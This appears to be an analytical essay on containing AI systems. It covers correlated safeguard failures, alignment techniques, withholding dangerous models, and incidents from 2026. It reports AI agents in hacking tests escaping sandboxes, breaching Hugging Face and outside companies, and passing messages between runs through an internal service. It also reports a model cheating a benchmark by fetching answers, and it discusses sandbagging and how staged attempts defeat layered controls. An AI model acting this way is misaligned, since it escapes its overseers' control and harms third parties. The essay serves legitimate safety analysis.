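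Containment is therefore most convincing for agents with narrow jobs, and for tests that can run offline. A bank could let an agent sort incoming letters into twelve categories and have little to fear from its motives. But if the agent is to negotiate with customers and move their money, the bank's rules must permit many actions that are harmless in one case and disastrous in another.

### Keeping the guarantee true

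A proof applies to one version of the software, and people keep changing software. Moon and Varshney's method handles part of this problem well, because Dafny can check a revised proof in seconds. Producing the proof takes more work, and each of their runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

Their experiment also shows how a guarantee can become empty without anyone noticing. The document-retrieving agent's important action was opening documents from an approved set, but the researchers' policy template covered only tool calls. For comparison, they let the AI see the agent's code while it wrote the safety property. It did not treat any of the agent's actions as the kind of tool call in the template, so it left that part of the record blank. The policy required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list, and because none were recorded,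 the requirement was true but restricted nothing. Dafny accepted the proof, and it passed all the researchers' other checks. When they hid the code, the AI treated opening a document as a kind of tool call, and the rule did restrict the agent. A company that added a new type of action to a verified framework could make the same mistake, and its engineers would still see a successful proof.

The usual defence is to block everything that nobody has explicitly approved. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, by a manager at the security company Forescout, recommends this for network access, along with short-lived credentials and a firm separation between test and live systems. With such defaults, a forgotten setting usually stops the agent from working rather than letting it out. But an unneeded connection left open may draw no complaint until an agent uses it, whereas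 somebody complains the same day if a connection the agent needs is blocked.

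## The view that several independent safeguards are needed

Developers cannot be sure they have closed every forgotten network connection or trained every bad habit out of a model. People who take both worries seriously favour defence in depth, which combines several kinds of safeguard so that none has to be perfect. But most of the benefit depends on the safeguards failing independently, and they often fail together.

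### Slices and holes

The psychologist James Reason pictured safeguards as a row of Swiss cheese slices, with holes where each one is weak. His model is especially popular in medicine. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close at random, and a patient is harmed when they all happen to line up. If a doctor prescribes the wrong dose, a pharmacist, a nurse and a computer check can each still catch it, so the patient is harmed only if all three miss it.

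According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, Reason also distinguished two sources of holes. Active failures are errors or violations by front-line workers. Latent failures, such as poor management decisions and flawed design, may do no harm for years. A decision to halve a hospital's night staff can make holes in several slices, while a nurse's slip usually makes a hole in only one.

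### How a shared cause undoes the arithmetic

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together in one case in ten billion. If they always fail together, they do so in 10% of cases, and the single technique is safer.

Real safeguards are usually somewhere in between. Engineers often describe them with the beta-factor model, in which β is the fraction of a layer's failures that come from a cause affecting the other layer too. For two layers that each fail with probability p:

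P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide by chance. If p = 0.01 and the layers are fully independent (β = 0), both fail with probability 0.0001. If β = 0.1, the probability is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011, which is roughly eleven times higher. The shared cause accounts for over 90% of that probability, even though it causes only a tenth of each layer's failures.

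This changes which improvements are worth making. Adding a third layer of the same kind, which the shared cause also disables, lowers the probability that every layer fails only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. Halving β while keeping two layers lowers it to 0.00059. Making each of the two layers ten times as reliable would reduce the joint risk a hundredfold if they were independent, but only about elevenfold with β at 0.1.

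The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) mentions 0.1 as a "presumably conservative" value of β for a first pass, to help analysts decide which groups of components need closer study. The nuclear industry's experience is with pumps, valves and generators, and there is no good reason to expect the same value for AI safeguards. Two filters built on the same language model could have a much higher β.

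Engineers lower β by making the layers different. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protection channels that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. But different layers can still fail from the same cause. The IAEA cites a study of the Surry nuclear plant in Virginia, where three sets of pumps supplied emergency cooling water. Two sets were driven by electric motors and the third by a steam turbine, but the analysts found that steam getting into the pumps could disable all three.

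### When similar models check one another

Software engineers once hoped to get independence by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 programmers at two universities and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. The task was again to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, kept the 48 programs that passed a first screening, and ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had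 failed independently. Failures overlapped even between programs written in different languages or by agents from different companies, and much of the overlap came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three deciding by majority. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once. Testing on random inputs also makes voting look somewhat more reliable than it would be against an attacker, who would look for inputs on which all the programs in a group fail.

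AI companies face a similar problem when they use one model to monitor another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that similar AI models write, defend and test. If the models share a blind spot, the first introduces a flaw that the second overlooks and the third never tests for. The paper also cites research in which more capable models made more correlated errors, and in which models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. If that pattern holds for safety monitors, β could rise as the models improve, unless companies choose monitors that work differently.

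Companies can measure how much two safeguards' failures overlap, at least for the attacks they think of. They can test a filter and a monitor separately on the same set of forbidden actions and record what each one misses. If each misses 10% and the misses are independent, about 1% should get past both. If 6% do, the monitor is missing six in ten of the actions that get past the filter, so it adds much less protection than its 10% miss rate suggests.

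### Where alignment techniques overlap

Dung and Mai ask the same question about methods for making the AI system itself safe. They compare seven techniques. Three train a model on feedback, one from human raters, one from another AI that applies written rules, and one from a supervisor weaker than the model (weak-to-strong training). In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the combined result. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals of its own.

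For each technique, they consider seven conditions under which it would have a non-negligible chance of failing. Their findings are as follows.

| Condition | Techniques exposed to it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
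| Models learn early to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow retraining makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
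| Good behaviour in training generalises dangerously | All except Scientist AI | |

The table follows theirs, but their text is less favourable in places. In the text, they describe deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, and extreme capabilities as a problem for Scientist AI.

The three feedback methods are the cheapest and fit most easily into current training, but they make a poor combination. All five conditions that threaten human feedback also threaten the other two methods, so a developer who uses all three is still exposed to all five. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Together they cover every condition except dangerous generalisation, though the cost of debate is still uncertain. Dung and Mai recommend more research on this pair, but note that nobody has yet shown whether debate works in practice. Scientist AI and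 iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses in the table, but companies in a race may not use them because they are too expensive or likely to perform much worse. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might use them instead.

They also argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with the usual weaknesses. Suppose a developer already has a layer that fails 1% of the time. Under the beta-factor formula with β = 0.1, adding a second layer that fails equally often gives a joint failure rate of about 0.11%. Adding a fully independent layer that fails 5% of the time gives 0.05%, less than half as much.

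Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It assigns no probabilities, so a remote possibility counts the same as a near-certainty, and counting entries in the table is only a rough guide. They leave out monitoring, evaluations and other safeguards around the model, which they consider promising because those work so differently. Containment would probably avoid several of the conditions in the table, since severing a cable doesn't depend on how training generalises, but extreme capabilities or an unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety could still undermine it. The study therefore supports combining alignment with containment more than it supports adding similar training methods.

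### Tests that remove several layers at once

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about security after the July 2026 incident. It wrote in a technical report that August that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust", and called for several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and mitigation.

The tests behind the incident could hardly have met that standard, because OpenAI had removed several safeguards at once. The models ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in its products, without the products' standard instructions and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent takes them. Raftari reports that Anthropic's models were also deliberately running without their standard cyber safeguards when a misconfiguration gave them internet access. Both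 companies therefore relied mainly on the sandbox to contain their models.

Suppose a product has three independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time. All three fail together once in a million cases. If a tester removes two of them, the product is unprotected once in a hundred cases, so the risk is ten thousand times higher even though nothing has broken. An estimate of β based on accidental failures would not include this increase, because the common cause is a planned decision that someone makes before every test.

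The missing safeguards might well have helped. OpenAI later ran auto-review on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But these experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself, knowing by then what to look for. The classifiers would also have flagged the models' work, but this would have been less useful because the test itself consisted of hacking, and blocking that would have prevented the test from running.

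A test of hacking ability has to remove safeguards that stop the model from attempting the exercise, but it can keep those that act only when the model goes beyond it. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring of its models' written reasoning to evaluations. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It has also put two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work. According to Raftari, Anthropic has added classifiers that block suspicious actions, end the task and alert staff. Such measures will sometimes interrupt a legitimate test, but that seems a minor drawback compared with relying on the sandbox alone.

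The safeguards that remained at OpenAI were also less separate than they looked, because a single internal service gave agents a way around two of them. The company had installed the service to supply agents with software packages, partly so that they would not have to contact the public internet directly. Flaws in the service became the agents' main way onto the internet, and agents also used it to pass messages between supposedly separate runs.

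OpenAI argues in its report that agents facing several independent controls have to get past all of them simultaneously. This is true in Reason's model, where holes open and close at random, but a software flaw stays open until somebody repairs it. If an agent faces three controls and has a one in 100 chance of getting past a given control on each attempt, it will need about a million attempts on average to beat all three in a single attempt, but only about 300 if it can beat them one at a time and keep its progress. In July the agents did advance in stages, over several days. Much of the value of independent layers therefore depends on somebody noticing and reversing the first breach before the agent gets past the second control.

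### Whether more layers cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a deeper objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that some systems are so complex that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. Systems with both properties will occasionally have serious accidents however careful the staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, metal plates added as a safety measure came loose and blocked coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

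Adding a safeguard can also make people less careful. Suppose a company has one safeguard that fails 1% of the time and adds a second, with β = 0.1. Its staff then check both less often, and each one's failure rate rises to 5%. The chance that both fail is now about 0.7%, not much lower than the original 1%. If the failure rates reach 7%, the pair is slightly worse than the single safeguard was, even though the staff probably feel safer.

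Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the best-known reply. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews, which run complex and tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents. They attributed this safety record to constant training, close attention to small signs of trouble, overlapping checks by different people, and letting junior staff stop an operation, as when a low-ranking sailor who sees a hazard halts a landing on a carrier.

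The dispute is hard to settle from accident records. The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, so it is hard to know how many others had the same habits but were less lucky. Perrow's theory is difficult to disprove because its supporters can always say that a safe organisation has not yet had its accident. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, some involving the safety systems themselves, and concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow more than he had expected.

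Lessons from reactors and aircraft carriers may carry over to AI better than one would expect. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* notes that investigations have found similar causes behind accidents in very different industries. OpenAI's package service fits Perrow's account well, because it was partly a safety measure and it created connections its operators had not foreseen. OpenAI also observes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. This is a reason to prefer a few simple, dissimilar layers to many complicated ones. For example, a physical air gap adds very little complexity compared with five AI monitors that share data and permissions.

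Perrow's other condition, tight coupling, fits AI testing less well. A reactor goes on producing heat after its operators shut it down, and a pilot cannot pause a landing halfway. Most AI tests can be stopped at any moment, though this wastes some time and computing power. But agents work fast, and staff have to be willing to stop them. In June 2026, weeks before the breach, an alert led OpenAI's on-call staff to the test in question, and they advised that it did not have to stop. A high-reliability organisation would try to make stopping the default. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of a severe alert that it was a false alarm, and it is working on a system that would end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. An automatic stop adds another layer, but a simple one, and a false alarm would do little more than interrupt a test.

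## The view that systems unsafe outside containment should be withheld

Alignment, containment and layered safeguards are all ways of making a dangerous AI system safe enough to run, but some people think nobody should run certain systems yet. They want developers to withhold a system if it could do catastrophic harm outside containment and the developer cannot rule out that it will end up there. Withholding means not releasing the system and, in the stricter version of this view, not training it further either.

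### When a small risk is too large

Suppose that releasing a system a year early would do $1 billion of good, and that a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. Early release would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of the catastrophe by less than one in 10,000. A developer would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that level. Nobody can release a dangerous system that many times as a test, so even if the true risk is low enough, the developer has no way to show it.

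Withholding a system is also easier to undo than releasing it, because a company can release a withheld system months later but cannot reverse a catastrophe. But delay can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later.

If an imaginable catastrophe were enough to justify withholding a system, the argument would apply to almost any new technology. Its supporters need some evidence that a particular system could do damage on that scale. The July 2026 incidents did far less than $10 trillion of damage, so the case for withholding depends mostly on what more capable systems would do in the same position.

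### Calls to hold back

Hindustan Times reports that in November 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the people building these systems, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" "Forever" is a very demanding standard, because even a 0.1% annual chance of losing power would add up to nearly 10% over a century. Russell regards the July incident as an early case of lost control because the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. He warned that something similar could happen in financial markets.

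His question concerns systems far stronger than people, so it does not settle what to do with an agent that is good at hacking but otherwise limited. Russell also pointed to a declaration that the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced in September 2026. It calls for mandatory tests before release and a legal bar on marketing any system that fails them.

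Amodei wants to slow AI progress rather than halt it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons. The first is that AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which could speed up progress further. The second is that OpenAI's agents carried out attacks beyond their assigned task. He warned that within six to twelve months, more powerful misaligned agents could create lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He first wants independent evaluators to work permanently inside each company. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and the rate of progress, and eventually wants coordination with other governments, including China's.

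Amodei thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But a dangerous system built more slowly is still dangerous unless the extra time has made it safe, so slowing down supports withholding but does not replace it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's standards far too low and argues that the company's own race towards superintelligence spurs on its rivals.

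### Systems too weak to do serious harm

A developer can accept this view and still release a system that would do no serious harm outside containment. An aligned system would qualify, but alignment is hard to verify. A system too weak to do serious harm would also qualify, whatever its motives. A chess program, for example, is harmless on any computer, even without safeguards. This is the argument from inability, and in its pure form it makes P(harm | E fails) close to zero.

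Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is an attempt at such an argument. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, it has this structure:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and what setting it is in.
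2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, as its results on tests of both indicate.
3. So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Either inability is enough to support the conclusion, so it could still hold if one set of tests were wrong. But both sets could be wrong for the same reason if the model deliberately performed badly on them (sandbagging). The reviewers noted that DeepMind had not ruled this out.

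The six reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, accepted much of it. They praised its clear structure, its thoughtful tests, DeepMind's decision to publish those tests, and its attempt to avoid the harder problem of proving alignment. They found moderate support for the claim that the model was not reliably stealthy or situationally aware on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use, which the safety case depends on.

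They also challenged the first step, citing two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample. If a careless change can get past ordinary controls and do that much damage, a deliberate one might too.

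The first step also makes the argument depend more on containment than it appears to. DeepMind reasoned that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. On an unmonitored computer, a model wouldn't need stealth because nobody would be watching. The case therefore supports the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro under oversight in its intended environment, but is much weaker evidence that a copy outside it would be safe. Even within that environment, the reviewers thought the comparison with employees was weak, because AI systems can work faster and produce more than people can check.

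The reviewers found important gaps in the case, given the high stakes of the decision, and attributed them to the state of the field more than to DeepMind. They thought that tests of a model's behaviour could not justify such a decision without evidence about how the company develops and manages its systems. Their standard may have been harsh, since they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

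### Why an inability case expires

Even a sound inability case, which argues that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities, applies only to the model's present abilities. Developers are working to add the missing abilities, because they want their products to understand their situation and because some of the skills that underlie stealth are also useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to state what observed behaviour would invalidate its argument.

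DeepMind's practice leaves a margin for progress between tests. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the dangerous level. Suppose danger begins at 100 points on some scale, the alert threshold is 70, and models gain 20 points between tests. A model just below 70 could have a successor at about 90, which is still safe. If models gain 40 points instead, the successor reaches about 110, and the company has a dangerous model before anyone tests it. Slower progress, which Amodei proposes, would keep such margins valid for longer.

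A model that cannot do something dangerous can also become able to do it without any training if someone gives it better tools, and DeepMind's case did not specify which tools it covered. Developers might try to make the inability last by removing dangerous knowledge from the model, but this would work only if the knowledge stayed removed.

### What developers have withheld

OpenAI has stopped parts of its work several times since July 2026, mostly for short periods. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI paused in response to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*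 requires safeguards at that level during development, whatever the plans for release. In August OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, teams of agents that OpenAI had set to attack its research systems escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they found, and said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI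 training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

OpenAI has withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a later version of Astra, for longer. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the company had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gives the model as an example of one held back. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks but, according to InfoCom, said the decision was independent of any security incidents.

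OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, also proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case and that any of them could veto the run. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, along with a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use or from there to release. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, and the managers who hold the veto work for a company with an interest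 in finishing the model.

These measures show that a leading company can stop expensive work and accept the delay. They fall short of the strict version of this view, because OpenAI resumed training after strengthening its containment, without showing that its models would be safe outside it. In November it acknowledged that it could not yet fully rely on alignment during research and so depended heavily on sandboxing. Some researchers at the leading companies go further and question whether to train more capable models at all until better safety methods exist, according to an Axios report relayed by Business Standard.

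### If rivals continue

Withholding an unsafe system can reduce the total risk even if a less careful company releases its own, though critics object that it achieves nothing. Suppose two companies each plan to release a system with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 2% if both go ahead and 1% if only one does. This benefit would disappear if one company's withdrawal doubled the risk from its rival, perhaps because the rival gained customers and money and moved faster. With ten such companies, one company's restraint would remove only about a tenth of the risk.

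Some critics worry more about who would hold the most powerful systems than about accidents. Amodei shares this concern. He opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected his proposed slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development.

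Common rules would weaken the objection by requiring every developer to take the same precautions. Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) announced that OpenAI would push for mandatory national safety requirements, though an American law would not bind a developer in China. In November OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability limits, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Amodei's embedded evaluators could supply that information, but OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

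### Testing a system before anyone knows it is safe

The other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody can know whether a system is safe to release without testing it, and the test depends on containment. The July incident happened during a test, so a rule against releasing dangerous systems would not have prevented it. Tests can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways that had not shown up in earlier evaluations. OpenAI paused access, improved the tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. It concluded that gradual deployment is valuable, and a strict policy of withholding would have left those failures undiscovered.

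Withholding a system from release still greatly reduces the number of times containment has to hold. If containment failed once in 10,000 runs, a thousand test runs would probably produce no failures, while a million customer runs would produce about 100. The advantage shrinks if testers switch off safeguards that customers would have.

The strict version avoids more of the risk by stopping training before a system becomes dangerous, but the developer must then predict the abilities of a system that does not yet exist. OpenAI suggests basing its limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within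 a perplexity limit and still become dangerous in a later stage of training.

Developers can reduce their dependence on such forecasts by increasing capability in small steps, using tests of each system to decide whether to build a slightly stronger one. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations before its largest run. The approach works if danger grows gradually and the tests detect it. If a step is too large, the developer will learn this only by running the new system, and will depend on containment during the test.

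## How often people leave the boundary open by mistake

Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google in 2026 show that skilled organisations sometimes give a test environment internet access by mistake, but it is much harder to say how often.

### The connection nobody knew about

Anthropic pays outside firms to build some of the tests of its models' hacking ability. One of them, Irregular, simulates a company's network and gives the model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew that the machines were connected to the internet, and the model had been told in its instructions that they were not.

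Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* helps explain how the misunderstanding between the two companies could arise. Irregular considers controlled internet access critical to some tests because real attackers use the internet, so a connection that is correct in one exercise may be a fault in another. The firm also typically has only 48 to 72 hours for an evaluation, and has to run several models through thousands of simulations before a release.

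Irregular's engineers made a second mistake in one exercise by inventing a name for the fictional target that matched a real website's. They normally check for such matches but missed this one because the site was obscure. In four runs, a model that had trouble reaching the fictional company attacked the real one. The matching name would have been harmless on a sealed network, but the open connection was dangerous even without it, since models in two other exercises broke into organisations unrelated to the fictional targets.

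Anthropic did not start looking for such cases until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and by the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic came across more runs with internet access, including a fourth incident, from January 2026. The earliest known case had therefore gone unnoticed for at least six months.

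### What the count measures

For the July review, Anthropic used an AI agent to search the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of those runs, or about 4 per 100,000, had ended in unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations.

The six runs include only cases where a model used an open connection to break into something, so they don't show how often people leave the boundary open. Irregular says that in the exercise with the unlucky name, models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs, even though they could have left. Anthropic has not published how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection. If 1,000 did, for example, the boundary failed in 0.7% of runs, more than 150 times the rate of break-ins.

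The total number of runs to divide by is just as uncertain. In a letter to Amodei, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs, and nothing else as severe. That is about 1.5 runs per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first figure, although both figures are based on almost the same failures.

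The seven runs were also not independent. Irregular built every environment involved, and four of the runs repeated one exercise, so they do not represent seven separate human errors.

A more useful figure would be the share of separately configured environments that contain a fault. The closest published figure comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April 2026 the company froze changes to its training environments and, during the freeze, flagged over 10% of the environments for problems. These included tasks that a model could cheat on and tasks that did not work, as well as misconfigurations, so the share with an open boundary may be far smaller. Anthropic later searched its recent internal evaluations and also found various misconfigured sandboxes that models had used without compromising anything outside, so faults of this kind are evidently more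 common than break-ins.

### One supplier behind several incidents

On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, after a misconfiguration by Irregular gave the model internet access. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had entered the protected systems of three companies in May, also during tests by Irregular (Xinhua, 2026, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*). Google said that the model stopped once it had determined that the companies were real, and that it did no damage.

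Irregular told all the affected AI companies about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google did not disclose it publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* reported the story, and said it had not needed to because its safety checks had worked as intended. Any count based on public disclosures will miss cases that a company considers too minor to mention.

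Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also lists OpenAI among the companies whose models got online and compromised outside organisations during tests at Irregular. These incidents would be separate from the Hugging Face breach.

These disclosures count as little more than one case when estimating how often AI companies leave a boundary open. Irregular itself says they are "not materially separate incidents" and traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario. That seems too simple, because Anthropic describes three different scenarios with an open connection, and the unlucky name affected only one of them. Still, one firm's practices were behind them all.

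The disclosures are more worrying as evidence of how far one mistake can spread. Reliability engineers would call a shared supplier a common cause of failure. Competing companies with separate systems were all exposed to the same error, and none is known to have noticed it before Anthropic's review. A single repair can also protect all of them. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that preventing models from getting online during a test is a matter of "basic control measures".

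In one reported case that did not involve Irregular, the security firm Frontier Security was testing Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, when the model got online and fetched the answers to the test. Security Affairs' *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* quotes Frontier as saying that the sandbox blocked most websites but not GitHub, where programmers publish code. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* says instead that the sandbox blocked incoming traffic but not outgoing traffic. This case is weak evidence because the tester is the only source and the two accounts disagree. OpenAI's own configuration error in September, which gave a research model limited internet access, is better evidence that the problem extends beyond one supplier.

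UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also reported that models took unauthorised actions on the live internet during its tests. Those incidents don't belong in the count because AISI had given the models internet access on purpose.

### Eleven months without a filter

People can also leave oversight switched off by mistake. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that the company disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people,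 but Anthropic concedes that many vendors could not have screened out a dangerous applicant.

The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the affected conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic eventually had a Claude model check every message people sent in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers, and 62 came from other sources. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

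The gap therefore probably did little harm, but it undermined a safety assessment. Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the filters were still off, rated the relevant risk "very low" without considering the contractor platforms. The company now says the risk at the time was "low".

A gap like this can last because a filter that isn't running produces no alarms, just like a filter with nothing to block. Suppose a working filter would block one exchange in 100,000. It should then have blocked about 1,300 of the 133 million, so a total of zero would have shown that the filter wasn't running. But someone would have had to count the blocks on each platform separately and know roughly how many to expect. The testers who asked for harmful answers were in the best position to notice, though they may have had no reason to think a filter should have stopped them.

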